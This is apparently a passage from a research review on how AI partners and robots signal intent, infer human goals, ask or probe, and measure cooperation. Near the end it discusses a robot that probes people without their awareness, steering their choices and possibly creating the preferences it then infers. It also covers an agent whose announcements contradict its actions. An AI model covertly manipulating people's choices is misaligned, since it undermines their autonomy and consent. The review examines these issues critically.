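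$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(G)\exp\Big(-\big(C[\xi_{S\to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\big)\Big),$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. The inner bracket is the extra cost of reaching $G$ by way of the path so far, compared with the best path from the start. A goal becomes less likely the more the robot has gone out of its way to reach it.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole motion:

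$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger at the start, when the observer most needs the information. Dragan and Srinivasa's program begins with the direct path and adjusts it step by step to raise this score. The resulting path swings away from the wrong goal, much as animators exaggerate a character's movements, although nobody programmed in the exaggeration. If the target is the middle of three goals, the program keeps to the direct path, because a swing to either side would suggest a different goal.

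### When a detour is worth its cost

Suppose the AI and the person earn 10 points if they choose the same goal out of two, and the person chooses each goal with the probability they give to its being the AI's. A direct step is equally likely under both goals, so it leaves the person at 0.5 and the team earns 5 points on average. A detour costs 1 point, but it has probability 0.9 under the true goal and 0.2 under the other. The person's belief in the true goal rises to

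$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82,$$

and the team earns 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 points.

Only the ratio of 0.9 to 0.2, which is 4.5, matters here. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives almost the same ratio for a detour that adds 1 unit to the trip to the true goal and 2.5 units to the trip to the other goal, since $e^{2.5 - 1} = e^{1.5}$ is about 4.5.

The detour lowers the team's average score if the person already has a good idea of the goal. Someone who is 90% sure of the goal beforehand will match a direct step 90% of the time, for an average of 9 points. The detour raises the match rate to 98%, but the team averages only 8.8 points after the one-point penalty for taking it.

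The detour also stops helping if the person isn't watching closely. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model inattention by dividing all the costs in the observer's inference by a number $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, the detour moves the person's belief only to 0.68, and the team scores 5.8 points. With $\lambda = 4$, the belief reaches only 0.59 and the team scores 4.9, slightly less than with the direct step.

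The formula only compares goals with each other. A path that adds 100 units to the trip to the true goal and 104 to the trip to the other would give the true goal a probability of 0.98, though a real observer would probably decide that the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the program raise legibility only while the total cost stays below a limit, which they call a trust region.

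### Early tests with robot motion

The first study recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the motion they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable motion 0.8 points higher than the legible motion on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, the legible motion scored 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable motion and 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

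For the robot, however, the reach meant to be predictable matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected the robot to move and got five different answers. One expected it to reach around the other object to avoid knocking it over, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. A single cost function can't describe what they all expected.

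A second online study, with 297 usable responses, varied the limit on how inefficient the robot's path could be. Legibility rose as the limit loosened, then levelled off. In a follow-up, people saw only the first half of the motion. Those who watched the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who watched a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

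All these participants only watched, but in the 2015 study *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, as the example with the 90% sure observer would suggest.

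The whole order didn't take significantly less time. Some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check, and lost part of the time they had gained. Still, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as closer to what they would have expected, although it was designed to be less predictable. When 16 other people compared videos without having to guess the goal, they chose the predictable motion as the expected one about 70% of the time. The people making tea seem to have found the legible motion easier to work with and concluded that it was the natural way to move.

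Legible action can also help teams of programs. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, found that a team with one legible agent outperformed a team whose members all used standard optimal behaviour.

### Choosing what to reveal

An AI can make its goal clear without telling the person anything they need to know. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came towards them. People needed to know which side the robot would pass on, but one controller made its destination as clear as possible instead. The destination was obviously the far end of the hallway, so legible and predictable motion were the same, and the robot drove straight down the middle.

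| What the robot's motion was designed to show | Rated competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Its destination | 4.6 |
| Nothing | 5.1 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 5.1 |
| A passing side adjusted to the person (two versions) | 5.7 and 5.8 |

Both adjusting controllers scored significantly higher than the other three, but they combined signalling a side with choosing that side to suit the person. Signalling a random side made people's movements smoother than no signalling did, but it didn't improve the robot's rated competence, so the better ratings may come more from the adjustment than from the signal. Participants also reported no significant difference in how easily they could tell where the robot was heading.

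In a second study, with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. The motion may have been clear enough for people to use even while distracted.

Sometimes the most useful thing to reveal is what the AI thinks the *person* wants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that people steer with a joystick while the robot guesses the target and helps. If two objects lie in almost the same direction, the person can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly, so they keep steering. Liu and colleagues give each robot action $a$ the score

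$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi(a \mid s, \theta),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the robot's best guess and $\pi$ describes how a person with each goal would act. The second term corrects the fault in the bonus behind Yu and colleagues' readable policies, because a move that is equally likely under both goals now scores 0, however typical it is.

Twenty people tried the system in a simulation that paused halfway to the target. They correctly named the robot's guess in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, about the rate expected by chance with two objects, and in 96% with a moderate weight on legibility. A higher weight raised this to 99%, but some participants found the robot too assertive, and the average rating for collaboration didn't improve further.

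In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible assistance reduced joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Judged on speed alone, it would have looked like a failure. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong about which object the person wants. The person would notice the mistake sooner, but would have to overrule a robot pulling harder toward the wrong object.

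### Tracking what the person thinks the AI knows

A person can also be wrong about what the AI has learned, and to correct the mistake the AI needs a second-order belief. The usual mathematical framework for such beliefs is the *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, define by enlarging the hidden state of an ordinary POMDP. For an agent $i$ that interacts with an agent $j$, each hidden state comes from the set

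$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

so it pairs a state of the world from $S$ with a model of the other agent from $M_j$. The model may be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It may also include agent $j$'s preferences and beliefs, among them its beliefs about agent $i$.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit of modeling another player with a game in which one door hides a prize worth 10 points and another hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening for the tiger's growl takes away 1 point and gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure that the prize is behind it. If a second player can also open doors, an agent using an ordinary POMDP has to treat that player as random noise. Earlier growls then become less informative, because the other player may have changed the situation since, and the agent never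 learns how that player behaves. An agent using an interactive POMDP can update its model of the other player during the game.

If the beliefs nest without end, no program can compute the exact solution in finite time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define versions that stop at a fixed depth, but even these grow quickly. The card-sorting task that Callaghan and colleagues used has only 24 possible rules, yet a learner could hold about 93 million different beliefs about them, even with probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%. A second-order learner would in principle need a probability for each belief that the teacher might attribute to it. Callaghan and colleagues' learner saves computation by not planning ahead and by considering only a limited set of teacher models.

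#### Two biases in teaching

In the task, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule by placing cards in two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape. The rule might be that red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, while green cards can go in either. After each card, the learner comments on what it believes. The teacher ends the session when they think the learner knows the rule, but has to continue if it doesn't.

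The learner looks for two biases in the teacher. The first is the *representativeness heuristic*, which here leads teachers to choose cards that resemble the rule and forget the ones that would exclude other rules. For example, if every red card so far has also been a diamond, the learner can't tell whether colour or shape matters, but the teacher may think the answer is obvious. The second is *confirmation bias*, which leads teachers to expect comments about the rule they have in mind and misread comments about anything else. The learner keeps several models of the teacher, each assuming a different degree of bias, and gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's cards.

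By default, the learner comments on the uncertainty it would gain most from resolving, such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." If it detects a misunderstanding, it first addresses what the teacher seems to think it knows. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

For a single teacher model, the value of such a statement about a feature $\phi$ is

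$$b(\phi)\,\hat b(\phi)\,\big|b(\phi) - \hat b(\phi)\big|,$$

where $b$ is the learner's own belief and $\hat b$ is the belief that it thinks the teacher attributes to it. Suppose the learner is 40% sure that the rule is about shape and estimates that the teacher thinks it is 90% sure. The value is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the teacher thought it was 50% sure, the value would be only 0.02. The learner makes the statement when the value is above a threshold that Callaghan and colleagues set by trial.

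#### What the teachers did and noticed

Each of the 30 participants in the analysis taught three learners, in varying order. One was the second-order learner. The other two had no model of the teacher's beliefs and could only comment on their own uncertainty. To keep the amount of information similar, one made two comments whenever the second-order learner would have made two, and the other made two comments at random times.

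After two-part comments, the second-order learner's advantage in informative cards was significant against both alternatives, so both the content and the timing of its feedback mattered. People also rated its feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 against 3.14 for both alternatives. But they were no more confident that it was learning or that they understood what it knew, and the sessions were not significantly shorter. Weak evidence suggested that they made fewer premature attempts to end the session.

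Callaghan and colleagues note that people taught the second-order learner better without necessarily being aware of it. Many participants wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. But the higher usefulness ratings show that people noticed some difference, and the tea study suggests that they can notice a benefit and be wrong about its source.

Confidence may also be the wrong measure. The second-order learner comments when it thinks the teacher overestimates what it knows, and a teacher who takes the correction seriously should become less confident for a while. It would be better to ask teachers during the session how sure they think the learner is, and compare their answers with its actual beliefs. This would also show whether the comments corrected teachers' beliefs or only prompted them to try different cards, which matters for deciding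 whether the learner was steering them.

### Stated plans and explanations

Telling the person what the AI is about to do seems simpler than showing it through motion. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested such announcements in the Counter Circuit layout of Overcooked. Their agent has one network that picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and others that carry it out, so it can announce the subtask directly. It did so when this seemed useful, for example when the person was in its way, and at most once every six seconds. Thirty-eight people played four games each, with written announcements, spoken ones or none.

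The announcements didn't improve the joint score. Teams averaged 114 points with them and 125 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Players who received announcements seemed to improve faster from game to game, but this difference was not significant either. Since all the groups reached about the same peak, it may only mean that the announcements slowed people down at first.

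The one clear effect of spoken announcements was to weaken people's sense of partnership with the agent. Participants rated this bond at 3.2 out of 7 with spoken announcements, 4.3 with written ones and 4.7 with none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a voice leads people to expect a committed partner, but this agent chooses its subtask again at every time step and often abandons what it has just announced. One participant who read the messages noticed that the agent announced one thing and did another, and began to watch its actions instead. Several others in the written condition overlooked the messages until late in the experiment, which may be why written announcements weakened the bond less.

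How informative an announcement is depends on how consistently the agent follows it. In the example with two goals, suppose the agent follows its announced plan 60% of the time and the person always goes along with the announcement. The team then averages 6 points, less than the 7.2 from the detour, even though announcing a plan loses no points. A detour is harder to go back on because the arm has already moved toward the goal.

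The person's experience may matter too. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Minecraft study in which novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing, while experts did worse with explanations. Most participants in their own study were experienced gamers, who may have worked out the agent's habits without help.

How often the AI communicates also matters. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes an agent that sends a message only when it calculates that the message will be useful. Twelve people worked with this agent, with a version that sent a message before every action, and with one that never sent any. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work and that silence left the agent's intentions unclear.

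Even consistent, well-timed announcements only pass information from the AI to the person. In the Overcooked study, one participant who heard the spoken messages complained that the agent had to guess what they wanted and that they couldn't tell it to do something else.

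## Asking and probing to find out what the person wants

An AI partner that is unsure what someone wants can ask. It can also *probe*, which means acting so that the person's next move reveals what they want. Both take time and attention, and much of what an AI could find out wouldn't change its next step. For example, an AI about to dig the foundation of a house doesn't need to know the colour of the roof.

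### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected gain in score from learning something before acting. With $a$ for the AI's action, $y$ for the answer and $u$ for the score,

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

If the same action is best whatever the person answers, the expected outcome is the same with or without the question, so asking has no value. Otherwise, the AI should ask when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

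In the earlier example with goals A and B, helping with the right goal earned 4 points, helping with the wrong one lost 8, and neutral work earned 1. Suppose the AI can help with either goal and loses 1 point for asking a question. When the AI is 73% sure of A, its best choice without asking is neutral work. A truthful answer would let it earn 4 points, so the question is worth 3. At 88%, the AI already expects about 2.5 points from helping with A, so the question is worth 1.5. At 98%, it expects about 3.8, so the question is worth only 0.2 and the AI should help with A without asking.

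The answer also has to be reliable. If the person sometimes misunderstands the question and answers correctly only 70% of the time, asking at 73% is worth about 0.8 points, less than the penalty for asking. The AI could also keep watching instead. Observing one more action would raise its expected score from 1 to about 2 with no penalty, so even if the answer is perfectly reliable, asking is better only when its penalty is less than 2 points.

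### Drones that ask and drones that watch

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system for search and rescue that can use either spoken questions or a person's movements. In question mode, if a person says "Get the medicine from the box" in a room with several boxes, a language model gives each object a probability of being the right one. If more than one object is above a threshold, the drone looks for more information, for example by comparing sizes or asking the person. It considers obstacles only after settling on a target, because an obstacle matters only if it could affect the route.

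The planner then lists the routes that might be best and the obstacles the drone would have to pass on each. Each question carries a penalty of 10 units plus 1 for each obstacle it covers, and the program finds the way of questioning the person that leaves a single route with the lowest total penalty from the questions.

Suppose the short route is open only if the drone can get past both a fire and a net, with invented probabilities of 5% for getting past the fire and 50% for getting past the net. Asking about the fire first takes 11 units, plus another 11 in the 5% of cases where the drone must also ask about the net, or 11.55 on average. Asking about both at once takes 12, and asking about the net first takes 16.5 on average. The drone should ask about the fire first, because the answer will probably rule out the short route.

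Under this rule, the drone never asks about an obstacle that can't affect its route. But it doesn't check whether the detour a question might save is long enough to justify interrupting someone, so it would ask even when two routes differ by a metre.

In 25 simulated scenarios, a drone that asked nothing succeeded in 71% of simple cases and 40% of complex ones. The planner always succeeded, as did a drone that asked about every uncertainty, but the planner asked 57% fewer questions than that drone. In a small test with a real drone and three spoken commands, the planner averaged 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 when the drone asked about every uncertainty. The drone states its uncertainty directly, so the person is unlikely to miss it. The planner treats every answer as correct. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether people found the questions clear or disruptive.

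In the other mode, the drone asks nothing and infers which task the person is heading for. Each task gets a score of

$$\exp(-0.3\,d + c),$$

where $d$ is the person's distance from it in metres and $c$ runs from 1, when they are moving straight toward it, to −1, when they are moving straight away. A task 4 metres ahead scores 0.82 and one 2 metres behind scores 0.20, so the direction of movement outweighs the distance here. The drone smooths these scores over time. When it is at least 50% sure, it joins the person on tasks that need two and takes a different task otherwise. Below 50% it keeps its current target, and nothing tells the person that it is unsure.

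This cut the time to finish all the tasks by 23% in simulation and 25% with a real drone, compared with a drone that always went to the nearest unfinished task. In simulation, the inferring drone's best guess about the person's target was right 91% of the time when people moved purposefully and 71% when their movements were ambiguous.

The type of task determines whether the drone asks or watches. Fang and colleagues leave it to future work to have the drone switch from watching to asking when confidence drops. They also did not compare the two modes on the same task, so the results don't show when asking would be better than watching for another few seconds.

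### An AI unsure which piece the person means

A person can clear up a misunderstanding only if they notice it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a human helper sees a target pattern and an AI worker sees 24 pieces, many of them similar. The helper might ask for "the pink piece" when several are pink. *Referential uncertainty* is the worker's uncertainty about which object the helper means.

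GPT-4.1's stated confidence was close to its accuracy on average, but it was a much weaker guide to which placements were wrong. In recorded games, the model placed the right piece 53% of the time. The probabilities it assigned to its chosen actions averaged 97%, but when Poelitz and colleagues asked it separately how likely each piece was, it gave the piece it had placed an average of 55%. In pairs of one right and one wrong placement, its stated confidence was higher for the right one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

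The AI's stated uncertainty also rose with some causes of error but not others. As instructions went from over-specified to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and stated uncertainty rose with it. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the uncertainty, because the AI tended to become confident in one look-alike instead of dividing its belief between them. An AI that is overconfident in this way will also underestimate the value of asking. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

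Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded turns to 210 people, who took the helper's role and judged whether the worker had placed the intended piece. In most conditions, they couldn't see the worker's board. One group read the worker's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Another also read a precise description of the piece. Two more groups read the description with an expression of doubt on some turns. For one of these groups, the researchers used the correct answers to put doubt only on wrong placements, covering about half of those placements. For the other, they put it wherever the AI's stated uncertainty was high.

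| What the person had to go on | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Message and description | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, doubt placed using the correct answers | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, doubt placed using the AI's uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

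With the original message, people did not notice the uncertainty and accepted right and wrong placements equally often. The description helped, even though the AI sounded just as confident, because people could compare the piece with what they had asked for. So an AI can help its partner catch mistakes that the AI itself has not detected.

Expressions of doubt helped when they were in the right places, but those based on the AI's uncertainty were in the right places only slightly more often than chance. About 64% of all placements were wrong, compared with 69% of those the AI flagged as uncertain. Out of 100 placements, 36 of them right, people who read only the description would accept about 28 right and 37 wrong ones. With doubt added based on the AI's uncertainty, people would accept about 22 right and 32 wrong ones, which is an improvement only if accepting a wrong piece is worse than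 rejecting a right one. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

Participants could also choose to undo the move, ask the worker to explain or give a more specific instruction, but they were watching recordings, so the worker couldn't respond. The study therefore shows that people would step in when they had better information, but not that their next instruction would have led the AI to the right piece.

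### How often language-model agents ask

Newer agents that carry out long computer tasks also rarely ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made parts of the instructions ambiguous or left them out. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. How often they asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so the harness is part of the reason agents rarely ask.

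A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and followed its rules, including any missing from the instructions. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instructions.

| Instructions | Observed success | Estimated success with replies |
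|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Necessary context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Replies would help most when the goal is missing, which is also the easiest gap to notice. When the rules are missing, nothing in the task looks incomplete. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks and broke at least one unstated rule every time. The test is somewhat harsh, since no agent can obey a rule it has never seen, but the same problem arises when a person forgets to mention a rule. The estimates of how much replies would help are optimistic, because they assume that one question recovers everything missing.

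The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points during a task. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-use tasks, a task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. Agents succeeded on 80% of tasks with complete instructions and 40% when the goal stayed unclear throughout. They succeeded on 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but on only 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway.

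Gulati and colleagues explain this by the share of the work that already depends on the missing information, and they assume that this work can't be undone. If an early answer is worth 3 points and half the work already depends on it, a late answer is worth at most 1.5. But programmers often undo work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through still gave 71% success, compared with 46% for never learning it. This result contradicts the warning in the paper's summary that answers after the midpoint are worse than none.

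Three models, all now several releases old, were free to ask questions and did so in 52%, 23% and 0% of sessions. The two that asked typically did so around the middle of the task, which is late for a question about the goal. The model that asked in 52% of sessions succeeded in 3% of all its sessions, while the one that asked in 23% succeeded in 11%, so asking more often doesn't guarantee a better result.

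### Leading the person to a revealing choice

Even well-timed questions have limits. Someone who says "I want oatmeal" has not said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to add or what to do first, and a robot that asks about each of these becomes a burden. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) uses this example to argue for learning from the person's actions instead. The paper's robot tries to bring about *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would act differently next.

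Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew. Both need kale, so an observer can't tell which dish it is when the person fetches the kale. Once everything is on the counter, the person has to put the kale in the bowl or the pan, and either choice makes the dish almost certain.

The robot starts with a list of possible goals and several plausible ways of pursuing each one. For each goal $g$, it averages these into a probability $\bar\pi_g(a \mid s, H)$ that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ after the history $H$. The disagreement at a state is the sum over all pairs of goals,

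$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s,H),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s,H)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ is above a chosen threshold. If someone making salad uses the bowl 90% of the time and someone making stew uses the pan 90% of the time, a common choice of $D$ gives 0.8. While both would fetch the kale next, $D$ is 0.

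In the example with goals A and B, watching one ordinary action raised the AI's expected score to about 2 points. If the action at a decision point has probability 0.95 under A and 0.05 under B, watching it raises the score to about 3.4. Leading the person there is worthwhile if doing so lowers the score by less than about 1.4 points.

$M$ counts every pair of goals equally, including pairs with a goal that the robot has nearly ruled out and pairs for which it would do the same thing next, so it doesn't measure this value directly. The planner therefore has to balance information against progress on the task.

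#### How the planner works

In the cooking task, the person and the robot take turns, and neither can skip. The robot simulates up to four moves ahead, following the five most likely actions at each step. It scores each sequence on how useful its actions are across many recipes and how much they would change the robot's belief about the recipe. It then takes the first action in the highest-scoring sequence, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again.

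When the robot favours actions that suit many recipes, such as getting a spoon or some water, its help is probably useful even if its current guess is wrong. It also uses up the steps that the recipes share, so the person soon has only steps left that reveal which meal they want, even though nobody has told them to show it.

#### Cooking results

Ghose and colleagues compared the planner with three others. *Bayesian Delegation* infers from past actions which task each partner is working on and chooses a helpful action, but does not act to gain more information. The information-gain planner, adapted from work on autonomous driving, favours actions with the largest expected change in its belief. The third is an earlier version of the critical-decision planner that ignores the history of the game when judging how revealing a state is.

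| Planner | Simulation, average extra steps over 30 recipes | Robot, kale and tomato smoothie | Robot, nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Earlier version without history | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The simulated recipes needed 18.7 steps on average, so Bayesian Delegation added more than 50% to their length. The new planner made its last wrong guess about the recipe around the middle of the task, earlier than the other planners did. The information-gain planner tended to commit to specific ingredients too soon, for example by fetching an onion when the recipe was a smoothie.

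The simulation suited the new planner in several ways. The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they followed the same recipe plans used to train the robot's goal predictor. Bayesian Delegation looked only two moves ahead, and Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it from a setting where both partners act at once. The robot also couldn't wait, so a planner with a wrong early guess had to keep acting on it, whereas a real robot could have paused to watch.

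Each of the two robot columns reports a single demonstration in which one of the researchers played the human cook. The demonstrations show that the system runs on a physical robot, but how people unfamiliar with the planner would respond to it remains untested.

### Plans that the person volunteers

Sometimes the person can show what they want before the AI has to ask or probe. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a maze game where two players take turns moving one token. Both know the destination, but each sees only the walls that block their own moves. Before handing over the token, a player can mark a series of squares for the partner to visit. The AI's planner, *IntentMCTS*, searches possible moves and adds a bonus for landing on marked squares, with the largest bonus for the last one. The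 bonus never exceeds the penalty for a step, so the AI can leave the marked path if it finds a much shorter way.

Eighteen students played three games with each of three AI partners. They reached the goal in 31 of 54 games (57%) with IntentMCTS, 28 (52%) with a version that used only the next marked square, and 21 (39%) with a simple shortest-path program. The advantage of longer plans over single steps was therefore only three games, and Chen and colleagues report no significance tests. Players rated IntentMCTS as less frustrating, but they were annoyed when it seemed to ignore their path. Some also marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped, but the planner could not interpret this message.

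*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) tested an earlier version of the game with people. In that version, players could write messages instead. Teams needed fewer turns when the AI could communicate, though pairs of people still did better.

### What asking and probing cost the person

A question interrupts the person, and designers mostly guess how much that matters. Fang and colleagues chose the drone planner's penalty of 10 units per interruption rather than measuring it, and with a penalty of 2 the planner would ask different questions. A probe avoids the interruption but can lead to a detour. The robot may fetch a spoon that the recipe doesn't need, or leave the kale for the person when it could have guessed correctly and added it itself.

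When a robot probes, it changes what the person does in order to learn what they want, and this can make the evidence unreliable. Someone undecided between a smoothie and a parfait may choose the parfait because the robot has already put out a glass and some yogurt. The robot would then become more confident about a preference it had helped create. Ghose and colleagues' planner can't detect this, because it assumes the person's goal stays the same.

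It is harder to get consent for a probe than for a question, because people know when they have been asked something and can refuse to answer or say that they haven't decided. A person who puts kale in a pan may not know that the robot arranged the choice or what it learned from it. The same method works against people who want to hide their goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, Ghose and colleagues' robot shows itself to make the hider run, then slips out of sight and watches where the hider goes next. Ghose and colleagues don't discuss whether people should agree to such probing beforehand. The robot's only human partners were researchers on the project, so the trials can't show how someone would feel on learning afterwards that the robot had been testing them.

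## What a shared score shows about collaboration

Most of the experiments described so far judge an AI partner by the team's results, such as soups delivered or steps saved. But in Counter Circuit, either player could do the whole job, so a team score of 60 points doesn't show whether the partners passed onions across the counter or one made all three soups while the other did nothing useful.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that many different joint plans in Overcooked earn similar rewards. In the human-AI games in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, team scores stayed steady. These scores probably hid any learning by the human players, because the AI could do most of the work alone. Pairs of people had to develop a strategy from scratch, and their scores rose as they played.

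### Counting useful exchanges

Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation by checking whether one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each game in the style of STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971. An action $a$ has *preconditions*, $\text{pre}(a)$, which are the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and *added effects*, $\text{add}(a)$, which are the facts it makes true. An action by player $j$ at time $t$ and a later action by player $i$ are *interdependent* if

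$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Such an exchange is *constructive* if the object ends up as part of the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a delivered soup, and the exchange does not loop. An exchange loops if the giver later gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had it in that state before.

Suppose the person puts an onion on the counter. This makes "onion on counter" true, which is the precondition for the AI to pick the onion up. If the AI puts it in a pot and someone delivers the soup, the exchange is constructive and adds to the count. If the AI puts the onion back and the person takes it again, the exchange is a loop and adds nothing. The exchange also adds nothing if the AI leaves the onion on another counter until time runs out, because the onion never reaches the goal.

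The measure leaves out cooperation that involves no exchange. Two cooks who use separate pots and keep out of each other's way may work well together and still have a count of zero.

### Two kitchens, one optional and one required

Biswas and colleagues studied 31 students, after a pilot with five others. Each student played 16 short rounds with AI partners made by four methods: Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training, Hidden-Utility Self-Play and COLE, which also trains its agent with a population of artificial partners. The rounds took place in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is required.

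| AI partner | Optional: score | Optional: constructive exchanges | Optional: attempts ignored | Required: score | Required: constructive exchanges | Required: attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum entropy | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

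In the required kitchen, the score and the number of constructive exchanges correlated at 0.81. Much of this follows from the layout, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so a team needs about four exchanges to make one. At 20 points a soup, the averages in the table come to almost exactly four exchanges per soup for all four agents. The correlation is therefore a good sign that the measure counts the right events, but it is weak evidence of how skilfully anyone cooperated.

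The correlation in the optional kitchen was only 0.19. Teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups on average, with about one constructive exchange for every two soups. Teams with Fictitious Co-Play delivered only about one soup but had more exchanges per soup than any other team. When agents played with copies of themselves in this kitchen, the COLE pair and the Hidden-Utility pair both scored 120, but the COLE pair had 10.2 constructive exchanges and the Hidden-Utility pair had 1.8.

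Researchers can design tasks that require cooperation. *NestRL* (2026), for example, spreads the ingredients so that no agent can complete a recipe alone. A delivered dish proves that both players contributed, but it doesn't show which of them chose the recipe.

In the columns for ignored attempts, an attempt is any action that the other player could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. Some of these actions were probably not offers, because a player who is holding an onion and wants a dish has to put the onion down first. The figures of 70% to 98% may therefore overstate how often the agents ignored someone who was trying to cooperate.

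A second test avoided this problem by pairing the agents with a partner scripted to supply onions over the counter. COLE ignored 89% of the partner's attempts, and the maximum-entropy agent ignored 76%. The other two agents ignored all of them and scored zero, so the score alone would have revealed their failure. COLE still scored 36 points with only 0.6 constructive exchanges, compared with the 4.4 that full cooperation would have produced.

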